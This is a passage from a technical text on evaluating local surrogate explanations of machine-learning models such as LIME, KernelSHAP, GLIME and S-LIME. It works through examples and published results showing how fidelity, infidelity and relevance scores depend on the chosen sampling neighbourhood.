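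Shanklin and colleagues describe infidelity as a combination of three choices: the distribution of comparison points, the squared gap as the penalty, and the mean to combine the penalties. The definition fixes the squared gap and the mean, but the evaluator has to supply the distribution. They also note that the units of infidelity are harmless in the sense that dividing f and every explanation by the same number leaves all rankings unchanged.

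Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the perturbation distribution among five mathematical choices that determine a feature's importance, and argue that studies should report this distribution with their results. For infidelity, this means studies should state which features each perturbation changes, by how much, what value replaces a removed feature, and whether the evaluator rescaled the explanation first.

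## How the scores depend on the sampling distribution

The line g(x) = 2x − 2/3 is the least-squares fit to x² on [0, 2]. Its scores vary widely with the interval on which they are computed, although the line and the black box stay the same. The table gives its scores on three intervals centred on x₀ = 1, with points drawn uniformly from each. Infidelity is computed for the coefficient, 2, and a label is positive when the output is at least 0.25, as before.

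| Score | [0.9, 1.1] | [0, 2] | [−2, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | −7.16 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.109 | 0.089 | 14.3 |
| Infidelity | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Label agreement | 100% | 97.9% | 74.3% |

The explanation scores best on [0, 2] by R² and mean squared error, but best on the narrowest interval by infidelity and label agreement, even though that interval has the worst R² of the three.

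On [0.9, 1.1], the line is about a third of a unit too high, which accounts for almost all of its mean squared error. Infidelity depends only on the slope, which is correct. R² also depends on the height, because it is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of f, which is just 0.0133 on such a short interval. The ratio is 8.16, so R² is 1 − 8.16 = −7.16. Lowering the line by 0.33 would raise R² to 0.9993 without changing the coefficient the user reads.

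On [−2, 4], about half the error (7.2 of 14.3) comes from the curvature of f, which no line can fit, and the rest comes from the line's height. Label agreement drops because x² has a second class boundary at −0.5, and a line can cross the threshold only once.

The general formula for a line fitted with radius r_fit and scored with radius r_eval is

mean squared error = (r_eval² − r_fit²)²/9 + 4r_eval⁴/45

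The first term is the extra error from fitting on one distribution and scoring on another, and it is zero when the two radii match. The second is the smallest error any line can have on the evaluation interval.

### Weighting samples and changing the distribution

Lemma 1 of *S-LIME* is the proof that weighting samples is equivalent, in expectation, to sampling from another distribution. Let ν(z) be the probability of drawing the on/off vector z and π(z) its kernel weight. The expected weighted loss is

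Σ ν(z) π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Write Z = Σ ν(z) π(z) for the average weight. Multiplying and dividing by Z gives

Z · Σ [ν(z) π(z) / Z] (f(z) − g(z))²

The terms in square brackets add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The weighted loss on the old distribution is Z times the unweighted loss on the new one, so the same g minimizes both. Z also cancels in R², so that score is the same for both. For example, suppose the points come uniformly from [0, 2], with weight 1 within 0.5 of x₀ and weight 0 elsewhere. Drawing uniformly from [0.5, 1.5] without weights gives the same best line, with an R² of 0.98 in both cases.

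*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) takes the kernel as the sampling distribution and treats LIME's uniform draws and weights as importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. KernelSHAP, the regression form of SHAP, has the same structure with a different kernel. On this view, LIME and KernelSHAP use the same squared error on different neighbourhoods.

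The equivalence breaks down for finite samples, because weighting lowers the effective number of samples and drawing directly from the narrower distribution doesn't.

Any penalty on the coefficients also has to change. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that a weighted fit with penalty λ is equivalent to an unweighted fit on the new distribution with penalty λ/Z. For 20 super-pixels and LIME's default image width of 0.25, Z is about one in a million. The library's penalty, measured against the average loss, is 1 divided by the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.001, or about 1,050 in the unweighted problem, which is large enough to push every coefficient towards zero.

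The penalty has less effect as the number of samples grows, so LIME and the unweighted version with the usual small penalty converge to the same coefficients. Tan and colleagues confirmed this on images, where the gap between the two closed quickly at a width of 5 and slowly at small widths.

They also derive how many samples are enough for each version to come close to the common limit. With d super-pixels, LIME's number has a factor of 2^(8d) that the unweighted version's lacks, and they conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. But both numbers are only upper bounds on the samples needed, and LIME's is very loose. For 20 super-pixels it exceeds 2¹⁶⁰, yet there are only 2²⁰ (about a million) on/off vectors, so a user could query them all and compute the limit exactly. The experiments are better evidence that LIME converges slowly.

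Weighting lets an evaluator reuse the same outputs of f to score a surrogate at several kernel widths, as long as enough samples keep an appreciable weight. But weights can't add points that the sampler never draws. If every sample either keeps or deletes a patch, no kernel can show how f responds when the patch becomes slightly darker.

### How far LIME's samples lie from the input

Tan and colleagues found that the samples LIME generates from an ImageNet photograph typically lie about 0.7‖x₀‖ away from it, where ‖x₀‖ is the length of the photograph as a vector of pixel values. In the version of LIME they analyse, each super-pixel is off with probability one half. If super-pixels that are off turn black, a sample loses about half of the photograph's squared length, which gives a distance of about √0.5‖x₀‖, or 0.71‖x₀‖. In their experiments, each removed super-pixel is filled with its average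 colour instead, which should put the samples closer to the photograph.

The kernel can't make these samples local, because only about two in 100,000 uniform draws have at most one of the 20 patches missing. At a width of 0.25, a sample with one patch missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with 10 missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The same collapse at small widths occurs with tabular data.

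The samples are also one-sided, because each one mixes x₀ with a reference picture, so a pixel can move towards the reference but never away from it. Tan and colleagues tried six references: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of each patch. They compared the top-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average index was below 0.7.

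They first build the weights into the sampling distribution. For on/off vectors, they keep each super-pixel independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. They call this version GLIME-Binomial and measure its stability with the Jaccard index of the top 20 super-pixels across ten random seeds. At a width of 0.25, LIME reached only about 0.4 with over 2,000 samples. The last column below gives their results for GLIME-Binomial with 1,024 samples, and the other figures are calculated from the formula for an image with 40 super-pixels.

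| Kernel width σ | Chance that a patch is off | Patches off per sample | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.000005 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.7 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 10.8 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 19.6 | 0.661 |

The nearly perfect stability at 0.25 is misleading if the sampler follows this formula. On average, 1,024 samples would contain 0.005 missing patches in total, so almost every run would consist entirely of copies of the original image. Two such runs produce the same explanation because they provide no information about f beyond f(x₀). R² would be undefined in those runs because f's output never varies. Drawing from the equivalent distribution avoids wasted samples, but at this width the distribution puts almost all its probability on the original image.

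Their second remedy replaces the on/off vectors with continuous noise. GLIME-Gauss adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input, and two other versions use Laplace noise (which has heavier tails) and uniform noise with the same variance. None of the three uses a reference picture or weights, and the samples surround x₀ on all sides.

Tan and colleagues compared the fidelity of these methods on 100 ImageNet images with two image classifiers, using 2,048 samples per explanation. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and it was generally below that of the GLIME versions at larger widths too. However, the library computes LIME's R² on LIME's own weighted samples, while GLIME-Gauss fits noisy versions of the whole image, so the comparison doesn't show how the two surrogates would perform on the same images. The near-zero values do mean that LIME's surrogate was almost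 constant.

For the three noise versions, they also used a score computed on points in a ball of radius ε around the input:

fidelity = 1 / (1 + mean squared error)

The score is 1 for a perfect surrogate and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The line in the first table would score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.07 on its three intervals. The scale is too generous for probabilities, because a typical error of 0.3 is very large for a probability but still scores 0.92.

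Fidelity tended to peak at radii larger than σ, as one would expect when noise in many features adds up. Compared with limiting the Euclidean distance, the peak came at a larger radius when the evaluator limited the sum of the absolute changes and at a smaller radius when the evaluator limited the largest single change. Laplace noise usually had the highest fidelity, but normal noise sometimes overtook it at large radii, so the ranking of the three methods depended on ε. Laugel and colleagues had also found that LIME's label scores changed with the radius of the ball.

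### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove a general result about this dependence. They define an explanation as the solution to

g* = argmin over g in G of E over ξ from N [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where G is the class of surrogates, ξ is a random perturbation of x₀, N is its distribution and ℓ is the loss. They show that eight existing methods solve this problem, each with its own N and ℓ. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME with normal noise) add noise to the input. Integrated gradients and gradient × input scale the whole input towards zero.

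To state the theorem, they define the distance between f and the class G:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

This is the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in G can achieve over the entire input domain. Suppose an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in a neighbourhood N₁. The theorem says that another neighbourhood N₂ always exists in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G). The proof is short:

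1. Find the input x_adv where the loss of g* is largest.
2. Let N₂ be the uniform distribution on the straight line from x₀ to x_adv.
3. The largest loss of g* in N₂ is then its loss at x_adv, which is its largest loss anywhere.
4. Since g* belongs to G, its worst-case loss can't be smaller than the smallest worst-case loss in G, which is d(f, G).

Let f(x) = x² on the input domain [−2, 4], with squared error as the loss. The line with the smallest worst-case error is 2x + 3.5, which is never more than 4.5 from the curve, so d(f, G) = 4.5² = 20.25. The line 2x − 2/3 is furthest from the curve at the two ends of the domain, where it is off by 8.67 and the squared error is 75.1. Either end can serve as x_adv. If x_adv is 4, N₂ is the uniform distribution on [1, 4], and the line's largest squared error there is 75.1, which is above d(f, G).

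The theorem is about the largest loss, whereas fidelity scores are averages. On [1, 4], the average squared error of 2x − 2/3 is 14.3, less than 20.25. The difference can be much larger if f is linear except for one narrow spike, because the spike determines the bound in the theorem but hardly affects the average loss over a neighbourhood that contains it.

The theorem also doesn't limit how far N₂ can be from x₀, since x_adv can be anywhere in the input domain. If the domain contains only points within r of x₀, d(f, G) for x² falls to r⁴/4, which is 20.25 at r = 3 but only 0.000025 at r = 0.1. For small neighbourhoods of a smooth function, the theorem's lower bound on the error is therefore close to zero. The theorem rules out a single explanation that works in every neighbourhood, but one explanation could still work in every neighbourhood that a user would call local.

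Han and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply when f itself belongs to G. The distance is then zero, so the theorem only guarantees that some loss is at least zero. Something similar can happen locally even if the black box isn't linear everywhere. A neural network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged, is exactly linear within each of many regions. If x₀ is inside such a region, one linear surrogate matches the network exactly in every neighbourhood that stays within it.

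The proof never uses the condition that g* fits well in N₁, so its conclusion holds for any surrogate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good fit in one neighbourhood reduces accuracy in another. The theorem also doesn't show that every ranking depends on the neighbourhood. The line 2x − 4 is further from x² than 2x − 2/3 is at every x, so it has the larger mean squared error and the lower R² in every neighbourhood.

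Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. For average losses, a direct comparison is stronger evidence. As an approximation to x² around x = 1, the line 2x − 2/3 has a lower average loss than the tangent 2x − 1 on [0, 2], but the tangent has the lower average loss on [0.9, 1.1].

### When the type of noise reverses the ranking

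Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a test that perturbs features instead of measuring the surrogate's error directly. Their main example is a small neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They chose 100 test inputs at random, explained each prediction with seven methods, and used each explanation to pick the k least important features. They either set these features to zero (binary noise) or added normally distributed noise to them (continuous noise), and measured how much the prediction changed. The change should be small if the explanation is good.

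With binary noise, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. With continuous noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern when they perturbed the most important features, where a larger change is better, and on a second data set, which covered credit applications.

A linear function of two features shows why the ranking flips. Let f(a, b) = 3a + b, with x₀ at a = 0.1 and b = 2. The gradient is (3, 1), so it ranks b as less important. Occlusion gives (0.3, 2), so it ranks a as less important. Each method does better under one type of noise:

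| Method | Feature ranked last | Change when set to zero | Typical change under noise of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | b | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | a | 0.3 | 3 |

The theorem is vacuous for a linear f, so the example doesn't depend on it. The experiments also support this, since Han and colleagues included linear and logistic regression among their black boxes and report consistent results across models. Much of the flip therefore probably comes from the difference between slopes and contributions, which are different quantities even when f is linear. Han and colleagues show that, for a linear black box, methods that add continuous noise recover its weights, while the on/off methods recover each weight multiplied by the input value.

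An evaluator who perturbs inputs by setting features to zero or by adding noise will favour explanation methods that perturb them the same way. The choice of perturbation therefore strongly affects which method scores best, even though the test uses only f and a ranking of features.

### Training a model to be easy to explain

Plumb and colleagues found that a gain in fidelity in one neighbourhood can carry over to another when the black box itself changes, although the theorem might suggest otherwise. They trained neural networks with an extra loss term that penalizes nonlinearity around each training input. For each input, the procedure draws points from a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every feature, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on those points. The extra term is the mean squared error of that fit.

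The evaluation used a different neighbourhood, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each test input. The explanations came from LIME, with its default neighbourhood, and from MAPLE, which learns its own. So there were at least three neighbourhoods, one each for training, explaining and scoring. All columns had a variance of 1, and the table gives the neighbourhood fidelity error averaged over 20 trials.

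| Data | LIME, ordinary network | LIME, extra term | MAPLE, ordinary network | MAPLE, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Red wine | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.0028 |

The error fell in every row, by 22 to 92 per cent, and the networks predicted about as accurately as before. The method also reduced the error on two larger data sets. For a network that predicts the release year of a song, LIME's error fell from 0.117 to 0.029. For a classifier that predicts deaths in hospital, it fell from 0.182 to 0.051 on the output for one of the two classes, and the accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

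This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to a fixed f. The extra term changes f and makes it easier to approximate, so it can reduce the error in many neighbourhoods at once. If the black box in the worked example is replaced by 1 + 2u + cu², where u = x − 1 and c sets the curvature, every error of the fitted line is proportional to c. Halving c therefore divides the mean squared error by four for every combination of fitting and evaluation radius.

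The evidence is limited because training covered a wide neighbourhood and scoring covered a narrow one inside it, which is easier than the reverse. Plumb and colleagues did vary the evaluation width on the housing data, and LIME's error rose only slightly as the width grew. They also tried other training widths on that data, and a width of 0.5 generally gave LIME the lowest error.

The other limit is that, for LIME, the error over the narrow evaluation neighbourhood mostly measures how closely the surrogate matches the prediction at x₀. On the housing data, LIME's average squared error was 0.14 both at x₀ alone and over the neighbourhood. After training with the extra term, both were 0.057. The two errors are also almost the same for LIME on the other data sets. So most of LIME's improvement in the table comes from a closer match at x₀, and these figures show little about whether its coefficients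 improved. MAPLE's results on Communities are more informative. The error at x₀ fell from 0.16 to 0.13 and the neighbourhood error from 0.31 to 0.24, so the additional error away from x₀ also fell, from 0.15 to 0.11.

### Comparing scores between methods

Published tables often compare the fidelity of several explanation methods. If each method supplies its own evaluation points, the scores can differ even when the explanations are identical. The next table gives the R² of three lines fitted to x² around x₀ = 1 with radii of 0.1, 1 and 3, and has one column for each evaluation interval. The lines all have a coefficient of 2 and differ only in height.

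| Fitting interval | R² on [0.9, 1.1] | R² on [0, 2] | R² on [−2, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.1] | 0.9993 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| [0, 2] | −7.16 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| [−2, 4] | −672 | −4.06 | 0.625 |

Scoring each method on its own fitting interval gives the values on the diagonal: 0.9993, 0.94 and 0.625. These scores make the first method's explanation look best, although a user who sees only the coefficients gets the same explanation from all three. Using the same evaluation interval for every method is fairer but not neutral, because the line fitted on that interval has the highest score in each column.

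*S-LIME* compares methods by R², with each method using its own samples and its own best width. Its method can shrink the neighbourhood almost to a point, where any smooth function is close to linear, while LIME has to delete whole segments of an image or time series. For three light curves classified by ResNet, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. At the smallest width, the sampler fades each segment by at most 0.01 per cent, so a high R² is little evidence that the surrogate still fits when a segment changes noticeably.

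*S-LIME* also reports recall, which doesn't depend on an evaluation neighbourhood. Recall is the share of the features used by the black box that the explanation includes, and the paper reports it for black boxes simple enough to show which features they use. For logistic regression, the new method had a recall of 1.00 on both the Compas data and a diabetes dataset, while LIME had 0.52 and 0.88. For decision trees, the two methods were almost equal (0.66 against 0.65 on Compas and 0.95 against 0.94 on the diabetes data). This supports the R² results for both kinds of model.

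*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* is closer to the second kind. It changes the surrogate but keeps LIME's perturbation procedure, so the R² values for the linear surrogate and the softened tree should refer to the same distribution. The definition of fidelity doesn't specify whether competing surrogates are scored on the same random draws, but with enough samples, using different draws would add only noise. The mismatch between weighted fitting and unweighted scoring is a bigger problem. Like the line fitted on [0, 2] and scored on [−2, 4], a surrogate can fit well near x₀ and still get a low score because of distant samples.

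The choice of points matters even more when a method fits a different region from other methods. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ABLE* that a local surrogate should reproduce the nearest part of the boundary between classes, because matching labels is too easy when all the points near x₀ belong to one class. Their method draws points around x₀ and applies an adversarial attack to each, a search for a small change that moves the point into another class. A second attack moves the new point back across the boundary. The two attacks produce pairs of points close to the boundary, one on either side, and the method fits a logistic regression to these pairs.

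Khadka and colleagues tested the method on all 18 combinations of six public tabular datasets and three types of neural network. They report that it had higher fidelity than LIME, GLIME and two other variants of LIME in 16 of them.

What this shows about the other methods depends on the points used to compute the scores. In the worked example, the class boundary nearest to x₀ = 1 is at x = 0.5, so the attacks might produce the pair 0.499 and 0.501. The line 2x − 2/3 labels both points positive and agrees with f on only one of them, so it scores 50 per cent. The same line scores 97.9 per cent on [0, 2] and 100 per cent on [0.9, 1.1]. A surrogate with its boundary at exactly 0.5 scores 100 per cent in all three cases, but only 75 per cent on [−2, 4], because it misses the other boundary at −0.5. A count of 16 wins out of 18 ranks the five methods only if all of them were scored on the same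 points, and the ranking then applies to the region those points cover.

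## What a high score does and does not show about an explanation

A high score for a surrogate g on a chosen neighbourhood of x₀ doesn't establish that the coefficients of g show which features f uses there, although people usually infer this from how closely g predicts f. The scores compare outputs, and two functions can give the same output at every sampled point while depending on different features.

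### A perfect score for the wrong feature

Let the black box be f = 2x₁ and the surrogate g = 2x₂. The black box ignores x₂, and the surrogate mentions nothing else. Suppose that in the evaluation distribution the two features have the same mean, the same variance s² and a correlation of ρ. Then

E[(f − g)²] = 4 E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 8s²(1 − ρ)

The variance of f is 4s², so

R² = 1 − 8s²(1 − ρ)/4s² = 2ρ − 1

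The table also gives the R² of the surrogate x₁ + x₂, which splits the credit between the two features, and the label agreement of f and g when both features are normally distributed and the threshold is at the mean.

| Correlation ρ | R² of 2x₂ | R² of x₁ + x₂ | Label agreement of 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 50% |

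At ρ = 1, the two columns might be a person's height in centimetres and in inches, put on a common scale. Every pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 then fits perfectly, including 100 and −98, so the data can't identify the right pair. Ridge regression would return 1 and 1 because that pair has the smallest sum of squares, so the choice comes entirely from the penalty. At ρ = 0.9, most users would be happy with an R² of 0.95, even though half of the credit goes to a feature that f doesn't use.

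Whether a score reveals the error therefore depends on the sampling distribution. The same is true of infidelity. If the evaluator raises one randomly chosen feature at a time by one unit, the explanation 2x₂ mispredicts the change in the model's output by 2 every time. Its infidelity is then 4, twice that of an explanation whose coefficients are all zero. If every perturbation moves both features by the same amount, the infidelity of 2x₂ is 0.

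Tabular LIME draws each column independently by default, which makes ρ zero, so with enough samples it would not return 2x₂ in this example. Garreau and von Luxburg prove more generally that features f doesn't use get coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise. They checked this on a kernel regression model that ignored its last six features, and those coefficients were zero up to noise. Their *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that for a linear f the average LIME coefficients are proportional to the slopes of f. The factor varies with the position of x₀ in each column, so two features with equal slopes can still get different coefficients.

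Methods that use real inputs don't have this protection, because they keep whatever correlation the data have. MAPLE fits its regression to weighted training points, and generalized infidelity scores a surrogate on a neighbouring test input. But independent sampling queries f at combinations that never occur, such as a height of both 190 centimetres and 60 inches, and the model's output there may have little to do with its behaviour on real people.

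### Features with a coefficient of zero

Users also infer from a zero coefficient that f doesn't use the feature. A high R² is weak evidence for this, even when the features are independent. Let f = 10x₁ + x₂x₃, with each feature uniform on [−1, 1]. The best linear surrogate is 10x₁, which has an R² of 0.997 and coefficients of zero for x₂ and x₃. But when x₃ is 1, moving x₂ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2. The product contributes only a three-hundredth of the variance, so omitting it barely lowers R². The same can happen with a purely linear effect. If f = 10x₁ + x₂, omitting x₂ from the surrogate lowers R² by just 0.01.

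The limits of a high fidelity score matter most to an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on something it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives the example of a watermark on an X-ray that might affect a predicted probability of disease. The paper considers attribution methods that are complete (the contributions add up to the total change in output) and linear (the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their contributions). With these methods, a contribution of zero does not in general imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive contribution does not imply that raising the feature raises the output. The auditor would do better to change the watermark and query the model directly.

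### Credit for features the model doesn't use

Giving credit to x₂ when f = 2x₁ can be reasonable if a researcher cares more about the data than about f. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this argument about two versions of the Shapley value in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The interventional version fills in missing features independently of the known ones, while the observational version fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. For f = 2x₁ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with normal features that have mean 0, equal variance and correlation ρ, the interventional contributions are 2 and 0. The observational contributions are 2 − ρ and ρ, or 1.1 and 0.9 when ρ = 0.9, and both pairs add up to 2.

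Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no importance. Observational Shapley values gave it some, because it correlates with the features in the model.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares interventional and observational Shapley values on two tasks. The first used a model of loan defaults. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were set to the average, one by one. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more, because the observational ranking can credit features that the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. The second task was to find which genes determine the response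 to a drug, using a response simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep only some members of a correlated group, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the model and still be more useful for finding out how the world works.

A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead readers about the quantity the model predicts. Suppose a skin sensor's reading is the sum of body temperature and room temperature, and f subtracts room temperature from the reading to estimate body temperature. A linear surrogate matches f exactly and gives room temperature a coefficient of −1. This describes f correctly, but it doesn't mean that a cold room is a sign of fever. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025)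 proposes a correction called PatternLocal, which regresses the features around x₀ on the surrogate's output and reports the resulting slopes instead of the coefficients. If room and body temperature are independent, the slope for room temperature is 0.

The surrogate's fidelity score applies to its original coefficients, not to the slopes in the corrected explanation, which describe how the features vary with the output. For f = 2x₁ with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, the slopes are 0.5 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, so the correction gives almost as much credit to x₂, which f ignores, as to x₁. The paper therefore goes too far when it describes the corrected explanation as faithful to the model because it starts from a faithful surrogate.

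### R² against features known to matter

When the black box is simple enough to read, an evaluator can check whether an explanation with a high R² identifies the right features. Gaudel and colleagues did this in *S-LIME* with logistic regressions and decision trees, using a medical table (diabetes), a criminal-justice table (Compas) and two sets of time series (FordA and StarlightCurves). For the tables, they measured recall and precision, which is the share of features in the explanation that the black box uses. For the time series, they measured coverage, the share of the important stretches of the series that overlap with the stretches in the explanation.

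They varied the kernel width on StarlightCurves and plotted coverage and R². Coverage peaked where R² peaked, both on average and for individual series. They conclude that R² is a good guide to the right neighbourhood when nobody knows which features a model uses. The next table gives the scores at the width with the highest average R² for each method. "Found" means recall for tabular data and coverage for time series. Fast Shapelets is a decision tree that looks for short patterns in a series.

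| Black box and data | LIME: R² | LIME: found | *S-LIME*: R² | *S-LIME*: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Compas | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, FordA | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, StarlightCurves | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Decision tree, Compas | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
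| Decision tree, diabetes | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Fast Shapelets, FordA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Fast Shapelets, StarlightCurves | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

For logistic regression, the method with the higher R² found more of the features every time. All four logistic regression results in the tables had equal precision and recall. For the trees, precision on diabetes was 0.81 with the new method and 0.80 with LIME. On Compas, it was 0.25 with the new method and 0.33 with LIME.

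A high R² doesn't guarantee that an explanation names the right features. On diabetes, LIME has an R² of 0.99 but a recall of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Each explanation has four features, so these figures would be consistent with about half of the explanations including a feature that the model doesn't use. A low R² doesn't mean the features are wrong either, since the surrogates of the diabetes tree found about 95 per cent of its features with an R² of only 0.46. A linear surrogate can't follow a tree's steps, but it can still identify which features cause them. These results support using R² to choose a width for one black box, but not comparing the R² of two black boxes to decide whose explanation is more likely to name the right features.

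On StarlightCurves, narrower neighbourhoods generally improved the new method's R² and coverage, except with Fast Shapelets. Fast Shapelets is a decision tree, so its output is piecewise constant. Very narrow neighbourhoods therefore gave coefficients of zero, and LIME did better in that case.

The evidence that the two peaks coincide comes from one data set and from models that people can already read. But *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti, in which the correct explanations were known, where focusing on high fidelity could be misleading. Methods that return rules missed more of the true conditions as the number of features grew, and methods that return feature importance left out relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

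### Relevance: does the explanation hold where it applies?

Even with the right features, a surrogate can be accurate on average and inaccurate for inputs that share those features with x₀. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measure this separately in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. Each of their features takes the value +1 or −1, f lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is ℓ(a, b) = (a − b)²/4. For a classifier with labels −1 and +1, this loss is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they match. They define two errors:

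- Fidelity error: F = E[ ℓ(g(z), f(z)) ], the average loss over the whole neighbourhood.
- Relevance error: R = E[ ℓ(f(z), f(x₀)) | g(z) = g(x₀) ], the average change in f's output among inputs that g can't distinguish from x₀.

In one loan example, an explanation attributes an applicant's approval to an income of at least 65,000 and a low debt-to-income ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 means that the model f would reject 2 per cent of the applicants who meet both conditions.

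Relevance error is hard to compute. Even for a single candidate explanation of a neural network, it requires counting over a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the number of features. Fidelity error is easy to estimate by sampling, so Koriche and colleagues prove a bound that links them. In their neighbourhood, each feature keeps its value independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−κ)), where a larger κ means a more local neighbourhood. They require g to have at most k nonzero coefficients and to be anchored, meaning that g(x₀) = f(x₀). Then

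R ≤ (1 + e^(−κ))ᵏ · F

The proof has two steps. Let A be the set of inputs where g(z) = g(x₀), and P(A) its probability. Because g is anchored, it returns f(x₀) everywhere in A, so the relevance error is also g's average loss there. The fidelity error is an average over A and everything else:

F = P(A) · R + (1 − P(A)) · (average loss outside A)

The last term can't be negative, so R ≤ F/P(A). The set A contains every input that keeps all of the features in the explanation, and these inputs have a total probability of at least (1 + e^(−κ))^(−k). With k = 5, 1/P(A) is therefore at most 4.8 at κ = 1, 1.9 at κ = 2 and 1.3 at κ = 3.

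A low fidelity error is therefore sufficient for a low relevance error, but not necessary. Suppose f approves anyone who has a high income or owns a home, and the applicant has both. The surrogate predicts approval when income is high and rejection when it is low. f approves everyone with a high income, so the relevance error is 0. But at κ = 0, where all combinations are equally likely, a quarter of the neighbourhood has a low income and owns a home. The surrogate wrongly predicts rejection for all of these people, so its fidelity error is 0.25.

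A relevance error of 0 shows that fixing a feature is enough to fix f's output, but f may not use that feature. If f approved everybody, the same surrogate would still have a relevance error of 0, but its fidelity error would be 0.5. Relevance also can't show whether f and g use the same feature when features are correlated. If f = x₁, g = x₂, and the two features are always equal, both errors are 0. Koriche and colleagues avoid this case by changing each feature independently. When all combinations are equally likely, both errors are 0.5.

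They tested two algorithms of their own, one exact and one approximate, against LIME on 16 public data sets with neural networks as the black boxes. They explained ten inputs per data set. Every method returned five coefficients and used the same 5,000 samples at κ = 1. The table gives errors on new samples for the exact algorithm and LIME on four of the data sets.

| Data | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
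|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Postoperative patients | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 data sets and the higher relevance error on 15, with one tie. Choosing between the two methods by fidelity would therefore usually have meant choosing the one with the higher relevance error. Errors vary widely between inputs (LIME's relevance error on credit approval is 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.047), so the gap on any one data set is uncertain, but the direction of the gaps is very consistent.

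Koriche and colleagues trace LIME's advantage in fidelity to its lack of anchoring, meaning that its surrogate doesn't have to equal f(x₀) at x₀. LIME's surrogate missed f(x₀) in all 160 cases, and in 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap was more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. LIME's relative advantage in fidelity grew with the gap (a correlation of 0.92). The bound doesn't cover LIME because the proof needs an anchored surrogate. On the cancer drug data, LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the limit of 4.8, while the ratio for the anchored methods never exceeded 1.95. Extra samples didn't help LIME much. On all four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, the anchored methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

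### Agreement with the model and agreement with the task

A surrogate that describes f correctly can still predict f's target poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measures this gap in regression problems. He fits one global linear surrogate to a neural network's outputs over the whole data distribution, so his results don't test LIME directly. He calls the R² between surrogate and network the linearity score, λ, and compares it with the R² of each model against the true target.

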